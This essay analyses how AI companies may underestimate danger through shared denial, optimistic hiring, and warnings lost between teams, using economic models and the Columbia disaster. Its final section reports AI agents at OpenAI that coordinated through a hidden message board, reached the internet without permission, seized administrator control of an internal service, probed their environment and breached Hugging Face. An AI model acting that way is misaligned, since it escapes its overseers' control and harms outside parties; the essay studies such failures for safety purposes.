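Suppose the news is bad, and a fraction *d* of the others deny it. A person who accepts the news stops working but still bears the results of what the deniers do. These results are worth (1 − *a*) × *d* × *B*, and waiting for them adds *s* times as much again in hope or dread. A person who denies the news bears the same results, gains or loses a further *a* × *B* through their own work, and pays *k*. In the meantime, however, this person expects *G* and enjoys *s* × *G* of hope. Subtracting one total from the other shows that denial is the more attractive choice when

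*s* × [*G* − (1 − *a*) × *d* × *B*] > *k* − *a* × *B*

The left side is the emotional benefit of denial, and the right side is its practical harm. Other people's denial affects only the left side, through *d*, and the sign of *B* determines the direction of the effect.

If *B* is negative, the benefit of denial grows as more people deny the news, because their denial makes the actual situation worse and gives each remaining person more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If *B* is positive, the benefit shrinks as more people deny the news, so denial limits itself. The others' optimism keeps a modestly useful project going, which makes the truth easier to face. Bénabou's example is bank staff who keep making ordinary mortgage loans in a mild recession.

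Let *G* be 10, *B* be −10, *a* be 0.1, *k* be 0.5 and *s* be 0.12. Denial has a downside of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If nobody else denies the news, the benefit of denial is only 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, so it isn't worthwhile. If everyone else denies the news, accepting the truth also means facing the loss of 9 that they will cause. The benefit of denial is then 0.12 × 19 = 2.28, so the last person joins them. The same people with the same news can therefore settle into either realism or denial. Denial takes over if more than about 28% of people are in denial, and dies out if fewer are, because they then do better to accept the truth.

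This version assumes that people fully believe what they tell themselves. In Bénabou's main version, they know that they tend to suppress bad news, so they partly distrust their own optimism. Realism and denial can then both sustain themselves only if

(1 − *q*) × (*G* − *B*) < (1 − *a*) × (−*B*)

where *q* is the probability, before any news arrives, that it will be good. In words, the harm that other people's denial does to each person must be large compared with the ordinary appeal of believing in a good project. If *q* is 0.8 in the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 9, so either outcome remains possible.

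The model assumes that people can influence what they remember and dwell on, that they all receive the same news, and that they value hope. Bénabou gets a similar result without the assumptions about memory and hope, for people who would rather not find out yet. These people put off finding out if other people's ignorance exposes them to more risk. A team that delays a test because it dreads the result would be an example.

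He also extends the model to hierarchies. If a manager's mistakes hurt the staff much more than theirs hurt the manager, the staff tend to adopt the manager's outlook, whether it is realistic or deluded.

When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally tested these ideas on a whole company or market. Some of the best evidence he cites comes from the American housing crash. Cheng and colleagues found that mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who followed other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. They would hardly have risked their own money this way if they had expected a crash, so the study is good evidence that they sincerely believed in the boom. It doesn't show that they got that belief from one another, because the business may have attracted people who were already optimistic.

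### Equity, secrecy and a shared mission

Bénabou expects shared denial mainly in ventures that involve a new and complex technology, have a large upside and a small chance of disaster, and are hard for people to leave. Frontier AI development fits this description, but whether denial would spread depends on who expects to bear the harm.

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give most of their staff a stake in the company, which ties each person's wealth to the judgment of colleagues. Enron's employees, whom Bénabou discusses, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved the money, though they could have done so at almost any time. But equity makes denial contagious only if people expect to lose money because of their colleagues' denial. If a company would earn profits for years before a danger harmed it, and staff could sell their shares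 in the meantime, as OpenAI has sometimes allowed, the denial would make them richer. They might still keep quiet for the money, but that would be an ordinary conflict of interest rather than contagious denial.

Nobody can escape a global catastrophe by selling their shares or quitting. One engineer among thousands has little influence over whether it happens, so that engineer's denial adds almost nothing to the harm they would suffer. When everyone else is in denial, each additional unit of harm adds *s* × (1 − *a*) to the benefit of denial and *a* to its downside, where *a* is the share of the outcome that the person's decisions determine. If *s* is 0.12 and *a* is 0.01, the benefit rises by about 0.12 and the downside by only 0.01, so worse news makes denial more tempting. For a chief executive whose decisions determine half of the outcome, the benefit rises by 0.06 and the downside by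 0.5, so worse news makes denial less tempting.

No one has tested this prediction on AI companies. They clearly don't deny the danger in general, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Any denial would have to be narrower, such as a conviction that the danger lies in a later model rather than the one the company is about to release.

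Secrecy helps a group stay in denial because outsiders can't remind it of the bad news. Janis also expected isolation to harm decisions, but the only laboratory study of it that Esser found had mixed results. Isolated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions, yet they felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more often.

A shared mission may be less harmful than it looks, since the cohesion that seemed to damage decisions in the pooled studies wasn't commitment to a task. It could still encourage denial by raising *G*. For example, someone who expects AI to cure most diseases has to give up a lot of hope to accept that the work should stop.

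### The less careful rival

In Hendrycks's invented story, executives answer their risk officer by pointing to less careful competitors. Real companies make much the same argument. Anthropic has described its decision to build frontier models as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be among the leaders.

This can be a good argument, as the earlier example with a 5% threshold shows. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, slowing prevents only half as much harm, so *L* falls from 19 to 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. If the chance is 90%, *L* falls to 1.9 and the threshold rises to about 34%.

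So much depends on facts that the developer can at least investigate: how far behind the rival is, whether it really tests less, and whether it would slow down too if someone else went first. The length of the delay also matters, because a company with a three-month lead can test for two more weeks and still be ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI kept the right to judge which projects were safety-conscious, but it accepted that in some circumstances it wouldn't need to lead.

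The belief that rivals are less careful shuts down discussion when people use it to answer a question it has no bearing on. A rival's carelessness may affect whether a company should slow down, but it doesn't make the company's own model safer. If a tester reports a worrying result and a manager replies that a competitor is worse, the manager has given no reason to doubt the result. It is also a bad sign if people conclude that they shouldn't slow down whatever they learn about their rivals. For example, they may argue that a narrow lead leaves no time to slow down and that a wide lead is too valuable to risk.

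An AI company's belief that it is careful deserves more suspicion than its belief that its competitors are reckless. If the staff of three companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong. In 1979, Tetlock compared public statements by leaders in Janis's groupthink cases with statements by leaders in the two cases Janis thought had gone well. Leaders in the groupthink cases praised their own side more but weren't more negative about their opponents.

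The same belief could make denial more tempting in Bénabou's model. People who are sure rivals will continue regardless have more to dread if AI is dangerous and less reason to think their own choices matter.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Bénabou's model suggests that a company should protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because everyone may prefer to ignore the news once it does. But if *B* is negative, a habit of denial leaves the group worse off on average, partly because it makes good news less reassuring. People take little comfort in a clean safety report if they know the company would have explained away a bad one.

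Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favored plan. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments comparing such advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. In one, a member of each group either really held a minority view or openly played the part of someone who did. Unlike participants who faced a sincere dissenter, those who faced the role-player responded by thinking of more arguments for the view they already held.

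In the other experiment, sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. Even when the others knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, the advocate was less effective than someone who dissented without being asked. Perhaps people find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know someone was told to make it.

These were small laboratory groups with little at stake, and the researchers mostly measured the ideas people produced rather than the decisions they made. A devil's advocate may also be better than no opposition. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used one made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus.

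An AI developer could easily assign someone to argue against each release, but its staff would soon treat the objections as a formality. It would probably learn more from employees who really think a release is unsafe, if any still work there. To find them, it could ask everyone at a release meeting to write down an estimate of the danger before the most senior person speaks and the others give in, as people tended to do in Leana's experiment.

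## Selection of optimistic staff

Whether a company still employs people who think a release is unsafe depends on who applies to work there, whom it hires and promotes, and who leaves. If each stage favors optimists, the company will underestimate danger even if no employee distorts the evidence or gives in to a colleague. This is a selection effect, because the staff are not a random sample of people with a view on the release's safety.

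*The People Make the Place* (1987), by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, explains how organizations fill up with similar people. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers pick the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Schneider called this cycle attraction-selection-attrition. He traced it to the founders, whose goals determine what kind of person the organization attracts. He also warned that people who have grown too alike may fail to adapt when conditions change.

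In 1998, Schneider and three colleagues tested the theory on personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 organizations. Managers in the same organization were more alike than expected by chance, as were managers in the same industry. The questionnaire was the Myers-Briggs, which many psychologists consider unreliable, and data from a single point in time can't show whether hiring, departures or the work itself made the managers similar. In 2005, Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled the research on fit and found that people who felt they fitted in were much less inclined to quit, but only slightly less likely to actually do so. This research makes selection at AI companies plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is, and none of it measured beliefs about danger.

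Promotion can favor optimists even at a company that doesn't want them. In 2008, the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor published a model in which managers compete to become chief executive. Managers who underestimate risks take bigger gambles, and the most impressive results tend to come from gambles that succeeded, so a board that promotes its best performers will often promote overconfident ones. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 project leaders think a shortcut in testing is harmless and take it. The shortcut visibly fails for five, and the other 45 finish ahead of their more careful colleagues. If the company promotes the 20 fastest, all 20 will have thought the shortcut was harmless.

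### Why averaging doesn't help

Suppose many qualified people estimate how safe it is to continue development, and their estimates form a bell curve centered on the truth. Only the more optimistic half are willing to join the company. The average of the upper half of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the center, so the average employee overestimates safety by that much.

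Averaging many opinions normally cancels out individual errors. The average opinion of 100 randomly chosen people would usually fall within 0.2 standard deviations of the truth, but the average for 100 employees would usually be 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations too high. Asking 1,000 employees would make the company more confident without correcting this error.

An error of this size can easily change a decision. If the true chance of danger is 10% and one standard deviation corresponds to a threefold difference in the odds, the average employee puts the danger at about 4.4%. That is just under the 5% threshold in the earlier example, so a company that polled its staff would continue when it should slow down.

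Real selection is surely less strict than this. If three-quarters of the staff come from the optimistic half and a quarter from the other, the average error falls to 0.4 standard deviations. Departures can also produce a lopsided staff, even if hiring is balanced. If a company hires equally from both halves but loses 10% of its optimists and 25% of its pessimists each year, it will end up with five optimists for every two pessimists and an average error of about 0.34 standard deviations.

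The calculation assumes that the truth lies in the middle of everyone's estimates, which may not hold. Employees may be more optimistic than outsiders because they know the systems better, in which case the outsiders are wrong. A company could investigate this by asking employees for an estimate on their first day and again every year. If they arrive optimistic, selection is the more likely cause. If they become optimistic later, they may have learned something reassuring or come to share their colleagues' hopes.

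### The unilateralist's curse

Optimism does the most damage when one optimist can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. In their scenario, any one of several people can carry out a project. Each honestly estimates the project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The project therefore happens if the highest estimate is positive, even if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea.

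Suppose a project is harmful, with a true value below zero by one standard deviation of the judges' errors. A judge will approve it only if they overestimate its value by more than that, which has a probability of 0.16. With five independent judges, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.84^5, or about 0.42. The chance that at least one approves it is therefore about 0.58, even if none of them is greedy or careless.

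Selection of optimistic staff makes the curse worse. If all five judges come from the more optimistic half, each approves the project with probability 0.32, and at least one approves with probability 0.85.

Within a company, the unilateralist's curse applies wherever one person's approval is enough. An executive who can take a release to five reviewers and stop at the first who agrees will get many harmful releases approved. Requiring all five to agree creates the opposite problem, as Bostrom and his coauthors also point out, because a single pessimist can then block a worthwhile project. A company can avoid both problems by having the reviewers pool their estimates before anyone decides, although pooling doesn't remove an error they all share.

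Rival companies can't easily pool their estimates, and none of them can veto another's project. If four developers decide that a kind of training run is too dangerous and a fifth disagrees, the run goes ahead. Bostrom and his coauthors suggest that people in this position should allow for the chance that whoever acts has probably overestimated the value of acting. With five judges, each would have to require an estimate about 0.8 standard deviations above zero to bring the group's chance of a mistake back down to 0.16.

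The figure of 0.58 is too high for AI companies to the extent that their judgments aren't independent. They read the same research and hire one another's staff, so if one company rejects a project, the others probably will too. But once one developer goes ahead, the others may expect it to cause the same disaster whatever they do, which gives them less reason to hold back, as the section on groupthink showed. One developer's mistake can therefore start a race that the others join knowing the danger.

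### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2024, OpenAI has lost many of the staff who worked on the safety of its most powerful models. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left. He told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building such a system and wasn't ready for it.

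These departures fit Schneider's theory, but they don't show that worried employees leave faster than others. AI researchers change jobs often, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that would allow a comparison. Some of the moves apparently had little to do with worry about danger. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, left that role in 2025 to become an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams. He said he wanted to get back to building things, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

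Obsolete also notes that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), left for Anthropic in August 2024. A move like this doesn't make the industry as a whole more optimistic, but if worried people gather at one developer, its rivals have fewer of them. This is a problem if the most optimistic company decides what happens.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that even a company with many worried employees can lose some of them. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat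 a competitor. He feared what competition would lead to later.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before reaching the six months employees must stay to own any of their stock. Researchers who quit other companies over safety had usually waited until their shares vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Stock can therefore delay the departure of worried employees, but it also gives those who stay a reason not to damage the company's value. Coxon also had a financial interest, since he still held shares in OpenAI.

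In his resignation posts, which appear in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first. If he is right, Anthropic selects people who think AI is dangerous but that they should build it anyway, rather than people who think it is safe, because anyone who thinks they shouldn't build it has little reason to apply. Such employees may judge a danger signal accurately and still be too confident that their own company should continue.

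David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned a few weeks after Coxon. His resignation set off the argument about iterative deployment. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, adds that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted Robinson's main criticism and called him sober and thoughtful, with no "pre-formed opinions" on the subject.

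Robinson's remark is about what OpenAI's staff have learned rather than how optimistic they are. People who have worked in aviation know from past accidents that a system can run well for years and still be unsafe, and a company that never hires them has to learn this for itself. His evidence is thin, since one person can't know the background of everyone in a large company. Experience in aviation also wouldn't have been enough, since Boeing's engineers had plenty of it.

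He also thought that AI companies lacked humility because it doesn't come naturally to people who "succeeded through their extreme confidence", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Goel and Thakor's model predicts something similar about promotion. OpenAI responded in People Matters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

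### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had been arguing against new designs for models that would write down less of their reasoning and so be harder to monitor. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

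OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three fired safety researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They mentioned a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had made public, but gave no details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

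The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. In September, a news site published details of GPT-6 Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. The staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

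The researchers say that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave each of them a different reason. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replied that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

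Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether the dismissals were justified. The company may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, and any developer would investigate a leak about the design of its best model. But whatever the motive, OpenAI lost three employees who advocated caution, including Wang, who had signed a letter that summer calling for an international slowdown.

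Strict secrecy rules may also unintentionally filter out cautious staff. Researchers who work with outside safety groups have far more chances to say too much than colleagues who don't, so they are more likely to be suspected when something leaks. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. These dismissals are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as OpenAI may have dismissed other people for leaks without the press noticing.

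### Worried people who stay

The strongest objection to the argument is that AI companies employ many people who are afraid of AI. Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job after saying this, which is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't drive out everyone who is worried.

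Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and its reputation for caution attracts applicants who share the founders' concerns, as Schneider's theory predicts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%. The two figures aren't closely comparable, since AI could go very badly without such a catastrophe, but Amodei doesn't seem to have become chief executive by being unusually hopeful about AI.

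In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The letter shows that selection has not left the companies with only optimists, but it is weaker evidence about the average employee. If the companies had 20,000 staff between them, for example, the signatories would be 5.5% of the total. Some of the others surely agreed but didn't want to sign, and some signatories may have been outside the teams that decide on training runs and releases.

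The signatories also asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. An employee can support that and still think their own company would be foolish to slow down alone, so the letter doesn't show how many signatories would call for a pause after an ambiguous test result.

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks a representative sample of a frontier developer's staff and similar people outside the company the same question about danger. Such a survey could settle much of this. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey came fairly close. He wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risks, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. But he chose people who already took the risks seriously, so his results can't show how their views compare with those of the rest of a company's staff. Without better data, the figure of 0.8 standard deviations shows what strict selection would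 do and is not an estimate for any real company.

Worried employees can have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that public criticism of AI companies works partly because the companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave. A threat to resign is powerful when the company can't easily replace the people making it. But once they resign, they can no longer use the threat, and the colleagues who remain are those who were less willing to leave.

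### Embedded evaluators

A company can also get a different view by letting in people it didn't hire. Embedded evaluators are independent researchers who work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to systems the public never sees. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to inviting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". Until then, outside testers had often received only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

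Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model designs, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Only METR has terms this generous. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that does narrower reviews, still needs permission to publish.

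The exclusion of model designs is a gap, since Balesni and Korbak specifically feared a new design that hid a model's reasoning. METR could still notice that a model was writing down less than its predecessor, but it might not learn why.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, for narrower pieces of work. The newsletter thezvi sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did.
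- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

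These projects are useful, and no law required OpenAI to agree to them, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

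The publication rules could have been worse. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which would tell readers that something was missing but not whether it was serious.

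Time is another limit. METR and a colleague from another group had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this point and adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of the evaluating team.

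Evaluators are not a random sample either, since people who choose this work probably worry about AI more than most. That needn't be a problem, because evaluators who overestimate the danger can offset a company that underestimates it, provided that somebody listens to both. It is a bigger problem if the developer chooses the evaluators and the employees they meet, because its staff's optimism can then carry over into the outside assessment. OpenAI could avoid some of this by letting evaluators pick interviewees at random from the full staff list, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories at random. Evaluators could also interview people who have recently resigned, since they would not be on that list.

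## Warnings lost or discounted before they reach decision-makers

Employees can report a danger and still not reach anyone with the power to stop the work. One cause is what Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which an organization's division of labor and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, even though no one is hiding it. Specialists see only their own part of a system, and each manager who passes their findings upward shortens them, so senior managers can read everything they receive and still not know what their staff know. This is how Thiokol's 18 pages on the space shuttle's seals became a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

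### What three teams know between them

Suppose three teams at a frontier developer study the same new model. One tests its hacking skills, another reads its written reasoning, and the third watches the network it runs on. Each team notices something odd that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. As in the earlier example, the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 2% and should slow down if that chance rises above 5%.

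Each team multiplies odds of 1 to 49 by 2 and gets 2 to 49, or about 3.9%. Each correctly concludes that its finding alone doesn't justify slowing down. But if the findings are independent, someone who had all three would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and get 8 to 49, or about 14%, nearly three times the threshold. With the findings kept separate, the developer carries on when it should slow down.

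A meeting between the team leaders and the chief executive won't necessarily help. If each leader reports "nothing above the threshold", she will hear three reassurances. To reach the combined estimate of 14%, she needs to know what the teams saw, or at least how strong each signal was. More teams can make the problem worse. Ten independent findings like these would raise the probability of danger to about 95%, but each team's own estimate would still be 3.9%.

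The findings are independent only if, once we know whether the model is safe or dangerous, one finding doesn't make another more likely. If all three teams noticed the same glitch in the same log, their reports count as one finding, and the right estimate is still 3.9%.

The chief executive also needs to hear from the teams that found nothing. Suppose a finding like this turns up 40% of the time with a dangerous model and 20% of the time with a safe one. Finding nothing is then weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If ten teams looked and only three found anything, the combined ratio is 8 × 0.75^7, or about 1.07, and the probability of danger stays at about 2%. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they left the undamaged flights off their chart, although in their case the omission hid a danger. A manager who dismisses an isolated warning may therefore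 be right, but can't know this unless somebody collects the reports that found nothing along with the worrying ones.

### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next morning. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its climb, and they had no clear footage of the impact. One tracking camera had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and a third showed only the upper side of the wing.

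Engineers asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to request military imaging, for pictures of Columbia in orbit. This was the first of three requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

By that Friday afternoon, before any analysis had started, shuttle managers had officially said they believed the strike posed no safety issue. A manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, wrote that the material on the wing's leading edge was "extremely resilient to impact type damage". A note for the next shift in the engineering support room mentioned the debris and added that if it was foam, "it shouldn't be a problem". Managers decided that the contractors would wait until after the weekend to work on the matter, but Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

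Those engineers accurately estimated the foam's size and speed, then used a formula called Crater to predict the damage. NASA and its contractors had tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. In the tests, the formula had predicted more damage than actually occurred, so engineers considered it conservative and discounted its prediction that the foam could penetrate the full depth of the wing's protective tiles. But Crater may not overestimate the damage from debris so much larger than the test pieces.

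NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities to handle an event this unusual. The analysts instead worked as a Debris Assessment Team that no shuttle manager led, in what the Board calls "a kind of organizational limbo". Their only guidance was a deadline of January 24.

On January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had NASA withdraw its request to the military for images. She had asked senior managers whether they needed the images, and none did, but she hadn't asked the analysts. When the analysts pressed for them, they learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", but without the images they couldn't show that the wing was badly damaged. As on the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof had fallen on the engineers who were worried.

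This was an unreasonable standard for a request to take photographs. Suppose losing the shuttle and its crew would be 10,000 times as bad as spending the effort to take the pictures, and the pictures would give NASA a one in ten chance of preventing the loss. The request is then worthwhile if the chance of serious damage is above 1 in 1,000. The analysts had enough evidence to put the chance above that, though nowhere near enough to prove that the wing had a hole in it.

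Managers had some reason to expect no harm, since foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights and all of them had returned safely. Some also thought nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. NASA later studied this at the Board's request and concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

NASA was under schedule pressure rather than commercial pressure. It had committed to launching a section of the space station by February 19, 2004, and the Board found that managers worried about the foam mostly because it might delay later flights. While Columbia was in orbit, Ham wrote in an email that an earlier briefing on foam loss "was not good," and she wanted a colleague to address the subject at a review the following week. She had doubts about the case for flying with this problem, but she was thinking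 about preparations for another launch.

Columbia broke up on February 1, sixteen minutes before it should have landed, killing all seven people on board. The foam had breached the leading edge of the wing, letting in hot air. The Board considered NASA's management practices "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam. Board member Rear Admiral Stephen Turcotte still praised the shuttle's workforce, saying "These are good people," as *Space.com* reported in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

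Structural secrecy explains only part of this. Ham and the head of the shuttle program heard about the strike within a day or so of the launch, but they didn't hear how worried the film engineers were or how little the analysts could conclude without pictures. *Probative Blindness* points out that accident prevention depends on people coming to believe that a situation they thought safe is unsafe. NASA's managers had turned down the evidence most likely to change their minds.

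### What OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The technical report OpenAI published in August describes these observations and two later alerts.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the first warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation of hacking ability and found that the agents were using a message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

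On July 5, after heavy use by agents had knocked out an internal service, responders to another alert found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

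OpenAI didn't know this for another week. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own agents on July 20.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. A separate team had seen the message board in May, so part of the problem was that information didn't pass between departments. But responders had found it again on June 27, eight days before the second alert, and the information apparently didn't even get from on-call staff to the leaders of incident response. Rebuilding the service then cleared the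 message board, removing a symptom those leaders hadn't yet understood.

Each observation had a fairly innocent explanation. A test of hacking ability is likely to set off security alarms, so the alert on June 27 was weaker evidence of trouble than the same alert would have been during a test of spreadsheet skills. The failure on July 5 could have been an isolated security flaw that responders had fixed. Someone with all the information would have known that agents could reach the internet, work together, and take control of internal systems. These findings were more worrying together because each ability makes the others more dangerous. They weren't independent, though, so it would be wrong to multiply their likelihood ratios as in the three-team example.

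OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had connected. When it reviewed its training records after the breach, it found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. Unauthorized communication between agents had also increased.

OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A headline on the technology site TNW, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. OpenAI did respond before the breach, on July 5, but that wasn't enough, and a similar quick repair in late June might also have failed. Keeping the evaluations off until someone understood what the agents had been doing would probably have prevented the breach. OpenAI had already stopped the evaluations for two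 days, so this would only have meant a longer pause.

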